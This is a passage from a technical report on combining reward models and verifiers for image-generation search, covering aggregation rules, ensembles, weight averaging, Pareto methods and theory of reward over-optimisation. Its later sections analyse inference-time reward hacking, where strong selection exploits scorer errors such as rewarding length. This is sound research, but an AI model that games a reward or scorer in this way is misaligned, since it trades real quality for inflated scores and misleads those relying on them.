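μ_m and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation of scorer m's scores over the candidates, and rank 1 is the best. In the penalised mean, r̄(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of image x's scores across the scorers, and β sets how much disagreement between scorers lowers the combined score.

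Take three images with these invented scores:

| Image | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.70 | 5.2 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.78 | 7.6 |

The next table shows the five rules applied with equal weights and β = 1. The minimum and the penalised mean use normalised scores, because a 0.70 from CLIPScore and a 5.2 from the aesthetic predictor are on different scales.

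| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 7.80 | 8.20 | 9.58 | C |
| Normalised average | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.26 | C |
| Rank average (lower is better) | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | B |
| Minimum | −1.39 | −0.34 | −1.02 | B |
| Penalised mean | −1.59 | −0.47 | −0.71 | B |

The raw sum picks C because the aesthetic scale is the widest. Aesthetic scores differ by up to 2.4 across the three images and CLIPScores by 0.10, so CLIPScore would need 24 times the weight to have the same influence. Normalising gives every scorer the same spread, but the normalised average still picks C because its aesthetic lead is large even relative to that spread. The rank average picks B, which comes first on CLIPScore and second on the other two. It counts C's lead of 1.6 aesthetic points over B as one place, the same as B's lead of 0.02 over C on CLIPScore. Ignoring margins limits the effect of one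 extremely high score, but it also makes trivial differences count as much as large ones.

Ranks depend on the other images in the pool too. Suppose the generator adds two images that score below C on every measure but above B on aesthetics. B falls from second to fourth place on aesthetics, and its average rank worsens to 2.33. C stays at 2.00 and wins, although B and C have not changed. A normalised average can shift in the same way, unless the program takes μ and σ from a fixed reference set.

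The minimum has a further problem with reward models trained on pairwise choices. Their training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless. For example, suppose two models give image X the scores 1.0 and 0.3, and image Y the scores 0.2 and 0.9. X has the higher minimum, 0.3 to 0.2. If the first model adds 1 to both of its scores, it still ranks X above Y, but Y now has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.3. Combining the models by summing their scores or by using their ranks would give the same result before and after the shift. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Normalising each model's scores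 within a prompt also removes the constant.

The minimum and the penalised mean treat disagreement between scorers as a sign of error. This makes sense when the scorers are versions of the same reward model, but less so when they measure different things. A plain photograph that matches its prompt, for example, should get a high CLIPScore and a low aesthetic score.

### Rank averages in image search

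The rank average is the usual choice in image search. Ma and colleagues used it to combine ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor, and Riise and colleagues applied the same ensemble to Infinity. The table gives their DrawBench results for beam search with 390 images per prompt.

| Verifier guiding the search | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
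| Aesthetic predictor | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| Ensemble | 6.92 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

The ensemble improves the aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward. Using the aesthetic predictor alone lowers CLIPScore, and using CLIPScore alone lowers the aesthetic score. ImageReward alone lowers none of the scores, but it barely improves the other two. When each model is used alone, it improves its own score more than the ensemble does. The ensemble achieves about half of that gain on the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, and three quarters on ImageReward.

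The ensemble maximises all three of the scores in these columns, so none of them is a held-out measure for it. For a held-out measure, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, to grade each FLUX image from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy, visual quality and originality. The average grade was 84.3 without search, 86.0 with the aesthetic predictor, 86.2 with CLIPScore, 87.1 with ImageReward and 88.2 with the ensemble.

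Ma and colleagues blame the aesthetic predictor's vote for the ensemble's losses to ImageReward on T2I-CompBench, which tests only whether the image matches the prompt. Riise and colleagues' best-of-195 results on Infinity are largely consistent with this. ImageReward scored higher than the ensemble by 0.03 on colour and by 0.04 on both shape and texture, the two tied on counting, and the ensemble scored 0.02 higher on spatial relations. LLaVA-OneVision, a much slower vision-language model, beat the ensemble in every category. An aesthetic vote therefore helps when images should also be beautiful, but it lowers accuracy when they only need to match the prompt.

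### An ensemble of eight verifiers

Zhitong Gao and colleagues built a larger ensemble for beam search on FlexTok. It sums the ranks from eight verifiers: ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore, CLIPScore, the aesthetic predictor, the generator's own token probabilities, CycleReward and Grounded SAM. CycleReward is a reward model trained partly on whether text and image convert consistently into each other. The Grounded SAM verifier finds the objects named in the prompt and checks their number, colour and position with fixed rules.

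Of all the verifiers, the ensemble had the best average rank across the measures. Each single verifier did best on its own score, and the ensemble usually came second. The pattern was the same in a repeat test on 300 COCO captions. The ensemble's lead partly follows from its design, because most of the measures are scores from its own members. A scorer that maximises the average rank over those members should do well on nearly all of them.

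GenEval is a more independent test, and the table gives accuracy on it in per cent. The last row uses GenEval's own metric as the verifier, which shows how much this search could gain with a perfect scorer for the benchmark.

| Verifier | Overall | One object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Colour of each object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 95 | 56 | 59 | 80 | 16 | 35 |
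| HPSv2 | 66 | 100 | 77 | 74 | 89 | 16 | 42 |
| ImageReward | 67 | 98 | 81 | 71 | 87 | 27 | 41 |
| Grounded SAM | 60 | 94 | 51 | 58 | 85 | 31 | 44 |
| Ensemble | 67 | 100 | 74 | 74 | 89 | 17 | 47 |
| GenEval's metric | 76 | 100 | 83 | 81 | 91 | 41 | 60 |

The ensemble ties with ImageReward overall. It matches colours to objects better than any single member, at 47% against 44% for the best one. But it reaches only 17% on position, while Grounded SAM reaches 31% and ImageReward 27%. The other six members reach 20% or less when they guide the search alone. With equal weights, the members that score position poorly probably outweigh the two that score it well. Weights that depend on the prompt could avoid this, but setting them would require knowing which scorer is reliable for which prompt.

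The ensemble is also slow. Gao and colleagues report that running all eight verifiers one after another takes about 422 milliseconds per image, compared with 59 for ImageReward. In a beam search with 450 verifier calls, scoring takes 190 seconds with the ensemble and 27 with ImageReward, and the overall GenEval score is the same.

### Why did adding HPSv2 to ImageReward lower GenEval?

Zhekai Chen and colleagues tested a combination of two reward models in TTS-VAR, their resampling method for Infinity. They put the HPSv2 scores and the ImageReward scores through separate softmaxes and averaged the results. A softmax turns the candidates' scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

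$$\mathrm{softmax}(r)_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

With N = 2, this lowered the GenEval score from 0.740 with ImageReward alone to 0.724. With N = 4, the score fell only from 0.744 to 0.741.

The softmax is a likelier cause of this result than a weakness in HPSv2, because it doesn't put the two scorers on an equal scale. HPSv2 scores barely vary, with averages between 0.305 and 0.315 in all of Chen and colleagues' reward-model tests. Two candidates with HPSv2 scores of 0.31 and 0.30 get nearly equal softmax values of 0.502 and 0.498, while ImageReward scores of 1.5 and 1.0 give 0.62 and 0.38. Averaging the two scorers' values gives 0.56 and 0.44, so HPSv2 mainly narrows the gap that ImageReward produces between the candidates.

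Their tests of λ, which sets how strictly resampling favours high scores, support this explanation. The combination gives almost the same results as ImageReward alone with a tenth of the usual λ.

| Score used for resampling | N | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, λ = 10 | 2 | 0.740 | 1.414 | 0.3106 |
| ImageReward, λ = 1 | 2 | 0.722 | 1.346 | 0.3087 |
| ImageReward and HPSv2 | 2 | 0.724 | 1.352 | 0.3088 |
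| ImageReward, λ = 10 | 4 | 0.744 | 1.461 | 0.3112 |
| ImageReward, λ = 1 | 4 | 0.742 | 1.410 | 0.3099 |
| ImageReward and HPSv2 | 4 | 0.741 | 1.413 | 0.3101 |

A rank average, or a softmax after normalising, would be a fairer test of whether HPSv2 adds useful information.

### Pareto combinations

All these rules reduce several scores to one number, which sets the trade-off between beauty and accuracy. Pareto methods postpone that decision. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and strictly higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front.

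In the example above, A, B and C are all on the front, since each is best on one score. An image with scores of 1.1, 0.75 and 5.9 would not be, because B beats it on all three. A search can safely drop dominated images if its scorers are reliable, but it needs another rule to choose among the images on the front.

The front also grows quickly with the number of scorers. If the scores were independent, an average of 4.5 out of 50 candidates would be on the front with two scorers, 11 with three and at least 40 with eight. Real scores partly agree, so the front is smaller, but with eight scorers it would probably still exclude few candidates.

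A weighted sum with positive weights always picks an image on the Pareto front, but some images on the front may not be picked under any weights. Suppose three images score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two scorers. All three are on the front, but no weights select the third, because one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use Pareto fronts to train a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, rather than to guide a search. They object to weighted sums because these set one target for all prompts, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. A search that compares candidates for a single prompt doesn't have this problem. For each prompt, they generate 50 images, score them with several reward models and find the front. They then train the model to move the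 scores of new images towards that front, using optimal transport to find the shortest overall route.

Their main measure is the share of images that score higher than the original generator's image on every reward model considered. On ICT and HP, the two reward models that best predicted human choices in their tests, the Pareto method reached 48%, compared with 30% for the best of four weighted sums and 36% for training on HP alone. On all four reward models (ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS), the Pareto method reached 17%, compared with 13% for the best weighted sum and 14% for HP alone.

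Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto method to one of the weighted sums in 80% of comparisons, to the untrained generator in 76%, and to the generator trained on HP alone in 61%. Training on a single good reward model therefore came closer to the Pareto method than this weighted sum did. The method also uses GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse and remove the reward model responsible, which left only ICT and HP in the later stage of training. Part of its advantage over the weighted sums may come from dropping CLIP and HPS.

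### Ensembles of similar reward models

A different kind of ensemble averages the scores of several versions of one reward model, trained on the same task and data but with different random seeds. The hope is that the versions make different mistakes, which averaging cancels out.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested combining reward models for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and checked whether the large model's score fell as the smaller models' scores rose. In best-of-N, selecting by the lowest score in the ensemble, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance, practically eliminated over-optimisation, even when they made 25% of the training labels wrong.

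Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On a summarisation task, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

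The reward models differed in ways that appeared only when they were used to select answers, not on the test data. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pre-training run rated its choice much more highly than models from other runs did. Two models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue. The gap remained with larger models. Models from the same pre-training run evidently share many errors, and fine-tuning with a new seed doesn't remove them.

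A simple formula shows why this limits an ensemble. If each of M models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With five models and ρ = 0.2, the variance falls to 0.36σ², so the typical error is 40% smaller. With ρ = 0.8, it falls only to 0.84σ², and the typical error is 8% smaller. Adding more models cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

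Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models from different pre-training runs did better than ensembles from one run, and both did better than single models. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the penalised mean. No ensemble eliminated over-optimisation. In one case, every member gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the user. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help there, because the members agree.

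This evidence comes from text, but image scorers share weaknesses too. In Su and colleagues' tests, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were all close to chance at judging position, so averaging them doesn't produce a scorer that judges it well. The scorers are also not fully independent, since PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all build on versions of CLIP.

### Averaging the weights

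An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as long to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models*. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pre-trained language model, with different training settings, and average the networks weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m$$

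Averaging the weights of several reward models produces one network of the original size. "WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" reports that this network is more reliable than a single reward model on unfamiliar inputs and less sensitive to inconsistent labels. In one summarisation test, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

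Averaging the weights of several reward models gives a different result from averaging their scores, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Weight averaging works when the networks share an architecture and start from the same pre-trained weights. Fine-tuning then usually changes the weights so little that accuracy stays high along the straight line between any two networks' weights.

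Networks can be combined by averaging their weights only if they share a pre-training run. Suppose one network detects colour in its first hidden unit and shape in its second, while another does the reverse. Both may work equally well, but averaging their weights gives two units that each mix colour with shape. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of networks that shared a pre-training run were weaker than ensembles of networks from different runs, so weight averaging saves time but loses the diversity that helped most.

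ImageReward and HPSv2 can't be averaged in this way because they build on different networks. A program can still combine their scores.

### Merging models with different skills

Weight averaging can also combine networks with different abilities. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) merges a reward model that judges only text with a vision-language model that can see images but is poor at grading. Both are derived from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, so their language components correspond weight for weight. The method merges only the components that both models have, and keeps the vision-language model's vision encoder and the reward model's output layer, which produces the score.

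The simplest method takes a weighted average of the parents. Another, task arithmetic, adds up the changes that each parent has made to the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{vision}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \lambda(\theta_{\text{reward}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

If a weight was 0.50 originally, 0.62 in the vision model and 0.46 in the reward model, the changes are +0.12 and −0.04. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.58. Averaging the two models equally halves both changes and gives 0.54, the same as setting λ = 0.5. TIES and DARE remove some of the changes before adding them, so that the two models interfere less. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves sign conflicts. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

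Li and colleagues tested the merged models on VL-RewardBench, where a scorer must pick the better of two written answers to a question about an image. The vision-language model scored 42.9% and the text reward model 38.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The text reward model scored only 43.8% when given the vision-language model's description of the image. Merging the two models by weighted average scored 51.0%, and merging them by task arithmetic with DARE scored 59.7%. Removing the image lowered the best merged model's score from 59.7% to 44.5%, so that model does use the image.

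The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, the best merged model reached 64.2% in best-of-8 selection, compared with 48.2% for random choice. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder academic questions, it beat random choice by only two to five points. The best merging settings also varied between benchmarks, so the method needs labelled examples for tuning even though it needs no training. All these tests concern written answers about images, so they don't show that a merged model can judge generated images.

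### Training one model on several sources

Training a single model on several sources avoids the running time of an ensemble and the restrictions of merging. HPSv2 was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, and the version of CycleReward in Zhitong Gao and colleagues' ensemble combines human preferences with its consistency objective. In their GenEval test, HPSv2 alone scored 66%, one point below the ensemble of eight, and took 49 milliseconds per image, compared with 422 for the ensemble. CycleReward scored 62%, so training on several kinds of signal doesn't guarantee a better verifier.

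Further training can also weaken a model's existing skills. HPSv3 predicts human preference better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, but lost some of that model's visual understanding. The two models share pre-trained weights, so they meet the main condition for merging. Averaging their weights would take little compute and would test whether one scorer for generated images can keep both skills.

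## Why can stronger search select the scorer's errors?

Even a combination of reward models estimates quality imperfectly. A search keeps images with high scores, but a score can be high either because the image is good or because the score overestimates its quality. Examining more candidates finds more images of both kinds. Whether the selected image keeps improving as the search grows depends on how common large errors are and whether they occur mainly in bad images.

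### Quality plus error

Write the score of image i as

$$s_i = q_i + e_i$$

where q_i is its true quality and e_i the scorer's error. Best-of-N returns the image with the largest sum, so it favours high quality and large positive errors alike. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it, and the winner pays too much.

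Suppose quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the expected winning score is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is quality in this case. With both means at zero, it is

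$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; s$$

With equal variances, half of the winning score is quality and half is error.

| N | Expected winning score | Expected quality of the winner | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At N = 100, the winner's score exceeds its quality by 1.77, and this gap grows with N. But quality also rises with N, even with a much worse scorer. If the error has variance 4, quality makes up only a fifth of the winning score, but best-of-100 still improves quality by 1.12. An inflated score therefore does not prove over-optimisation, which requires quality to fall.

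### When very large errors are common

A normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, so an occasional enormous error is to be expected. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what selection does in that case. They assume that error and quality are independent, and that the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the quality. Then

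$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,q \mid q + e \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[q]$$

Outputs with extremely high scores are, on average, no better than an output picked at random. An extreme score could come from extreme quality or from one enormous error, and the error is far more common. An output with an error that large will be selected whatever its quality. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

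A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the selected image's expected quality changes as the number of images, N, grows. The example uses the normal distributions from above, but each image also has a 1% chance of a glitch that gives it a huge score. The glitches vary so much in size that quality has almost no influence on which glitched image scores highest. If any of the N images has a glitch, the selected image's expected quality is about 0. Otherwise, it is the same as in the example without glitches.

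| N | Chance of at least one glitch | Quality without glitches | Quality with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.29 | 0.00 |

Here the score keeps rising as N grows, but quality peaks near N = 25 and then falls back to the average. This is over-optimisation, and it occurs with a scorer that works normally on 99 out of 100 images.

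Kwa and colleagues also prove that raising the threshold raises expected quality without limit if large errors become rare fast enough, error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Because this result depends on how rare large errors are, they measured the tails of the score distributions of two language reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards and found no rewards large enough to cause the catastrophic case, though such a search covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

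### How far does best-of-N move the distribution?

Researchers commonly measure how strongly a search selects by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the images it returns and the images the generator normally makes. The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

For best-of-N it follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible images for a prompt by score, and let u be the share of the generator's output that scores lower than a given image. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it has density N u^{N−1}, which piles up near 1 as N grows. The divergence is therefore

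$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 20, the number of candidates Guo and colleagues used with Show-o, this is 3.00 − 0.95, or about 2.05 nats. The same figure applies to PARM, which also ranks 20 independent candidates but by a more complicated rule. The figure grows slowly with N, reaching 3.6 nats for best-of-100 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is, because that is the divergence from always returning the better output. The bound is nearly exact when repeated outputs are unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates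 the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is about 0.0002 nats when δ is one in ten billion and N is 1,000.

### Selecting at every step

A search that selects during generation can move the distribution much further. The bound in this subsection is original to this report, although Beirami and colleagues bound the divergence of a related method that selects text block by block.

Take greedy selection with v steps. At each step the generator draws M independent extensions of the current partial image, and the verifier keeps the one with the highest score. Let p be the generator's distribution, π the distribution of the search's output, and x_t whatever the generator adds at step t. The chain rule for the divergence splits the total into one term per step:

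$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t=1}^{v} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big] \le v\left(\log M - \frac{M-1}{M}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each step is a best-of-M selection among extensions of the same partial image. Lookahead doesn't change the limit, because the verifier selects an extension together with its temporary continuation, and discarding the continuation cannot increase the divergence.

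With nine steps and M = 10, each step allows up to 1.40 nats, so the whole search allows up to 12.6. The verifier scores 90 candidates. Best-of-90 makes the same number of verifier calls but is limited to 3.5 nats. Best-of-N would need roughly 800,000 complete images to reach 12.6.

This is an upper bound, and a search may stay well below it. If only two or three extensions are plausible at some step, that step contributes less than 1.40 nats. Divergence also doesn't necessarily raise the final score. When early scores are mostly noise, selecting on them changes which images come out without raising their final scores. In Infinity, greedy selection from 15 candidates at each of the model's 13 scales allows up to 23.1 nats, more than five times the limit of 4.3 for best-of-195. But in Riise and colleagues' tests with 195 images, greedy selection raised the ImageReward score only about a fifth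 more than best-of-N did.

### Scaling laws from language models

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. Leo Gao and colleagues avoided this by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs from a language model, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a small model and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

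Let d be the square root of the divergence, and set the average reward without selection to zero. For best-of-N, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α describes how quickly selection helps at first and β how strongly it backfires later. The team chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000. They then tested it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well.

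The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak and its height are

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| N | Divergence in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
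| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first 20 candidates provide more than 80% of the possible gain. After the peak, the decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of log N. In this example, best-of-N would need about 200 billion candidates to lose the entire gain. A method that can reach a large divergence with few candidates is much less protected from this loss.

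Larger reward models had a higher α and a lower β, so the gold reward reached a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Selection improved a 6-billion-parameter language model less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because the larger model's answers were already better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

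The smooth curve is an average over many questions, so individual questions may not follow it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a small-model score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is only a stand-in, and its mistakes don't show up in the experiment.

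Leo Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the language model on the reward, follows a different formula from best-of-N. It also used far more divergence for the same change in reward. They concluded that divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, and they did not test beam search. The best-of-N formula therefore can't simply be applied to the 12.6 nats above to predict the result of a greedy search.

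### Why does true reward fall?

With independent normal errors, quality would keep rising as search got stronger, so such errors can't explain the decline. Leo Gao and colleagues associate α with the effect of selecting on noise, which makes the true gain smaller than the proxy gain, as in the first table. They attribute the later decline, described by β, mostly to selection moving outputs away from the examples on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and strong selection then finds answers that are much too long.

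Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, which would rule out a decline in quality if error and quality were independent. They therefore infer that the two are dependent. The features that wrongly raise an output's score may be ones that people dislike.

Dependence between error and quality can undermine selection even when the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from the same paper, quality is standard normal. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get errors with mean zero and variance 4, and all others are scored perfectly. Exceptional quality is so rare that nearly all extreme scores belong to outputs in the middle range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected quality of the selected outputs tends to 0 as selection becomes stronger. It should tend to 1, because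 outputs at the top of the middle range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. In either case it stays bounded, whereas with a perfect scorer it would keep rising.

The errors can also be confined to the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and constructed a scorer that agreed with the true reward everywhere except in the top few per cent, where a higher score meant a worse answer. As N grew, the true reward first rose and then collapsed, because the selected answer became more likely to come from the top scores. The chance that it comes from the top 5% is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% for N = 10, 64% for N = 20 and over 99% for N = 100. In a test on typical outputs, this scorer would be accurate 95% of the time, but at N = 100 almost every selected answer comes from the other 5%.

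### When does best-of-N stop helping?

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If true quality alternated between good and bad over several wide bands of scores, expected true reward could rise and fall repeatedly as larger N moved the selected image from band to band. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. In that common case, someone tuning N who sees quality rise and then start to fall doesn't need to look for a second peak.

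In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the analysis concerns the size of the loss. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary outputs of the generator. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as the generator does, so it can raise the mean squared error at most N-fold. An average absolute error is never larger than the square root of the mean squared error, which gives

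$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}\,|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}\,[e^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

Against this stands the benefit of more candidates. Compare best-of-N with an ideal selector, and let C be a coverage coefficient that measures how rarely the generator produces what the ideal selector would return. If the ideal selector picks at random from the best tenth of the generator's outputs, C is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the loss compared with the ideal is at most about

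$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls with N and the second rises. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.03 at N = 10, 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.00 at N = 10,000. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^{2/3}, so reducing the scorer's error to one eighth makes the best N four times as large.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable in general, up to logarithmic factors. For any N, some combination of generator and scorer makes best-of-N lose about √(Nε²). This is a worst case, in which the scorer's errors fall on the candidates that best-of-N selects, and the normal example shows that a scorer can be quite inaccurate without causing any decline. But in experiments with several language models, they found that best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N increased.

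How much selection a scorer can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Selection beyond about log M nats brings no further gain, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Experiments tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As M increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward of the smallest reward model closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992. A fit to log M was almost as good, at 0.990, while a fit proportional to M reached only 0.571. More data therefore helps, but slowly, because 500 times as many comparisons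 increase the square root of log M by only 40%.

The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. This can help it learn more from the same data, but it can also spread a mistake to every output that shares a feature.

### Beam search with imperfect verifiers

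Theory for beam search is newer and covers a narrower case. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search that prunes partial answers by the language model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among finished answers.

Beam search has an advantage over best-of-N because it finds the right answer one step at a time. Suppose the correct answer takes ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.5. A complete sample is correct once in 1,024 attempts on average, while beam search only has to find a step that the model gets right half the time. The best-of-N guarantee depends on the product of the ten difficulties, while the main search term for beam search depends on the hardest single step.

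He and colleagues split the remaining loss into two parts. One is the chance that the search drops the correct answer along the way, which shrinks as the search draws more samples per step. The other is the reward model's error in the final choice, which more sampling doesn't remove. Because the search can't recover a correct beginning once it has dropped it, the proof assumes that this beginning is always more probable, on average per token, than any competing one. They also construct a case where this assumption fails and a search that keeps one candidate drops the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

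Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, examine which verifier errors extra computation can remove. They had language models judge their own solutions repeatedly and averaged the scores. If p is the probability that an incorrect solution scores at least as high as a correct one, then

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

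The variance measures how often the verdict changes between repetitions. If the verdict on a pair is wrong with probability p = 0.3, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. Averaging more judgements pushes p towards 0 for some pairs and towards 1 for others. The variance disappears in both cases, but the verdicts on pairs near 1 become wrong every time. In the experiments, variance generally fell with more computation while bias levelled off, and the team estimates that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error. They point out that such errors compound in a search over partial solutions, because dropping a promising partial solution affects everything generated afterwards.

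### Which assumptions hold for images?

The divergence bounds also apply here because they require only independent draws from the generator and a scorer that assigns one number to each candidate. Tied scores can only make the true divergence smaller.

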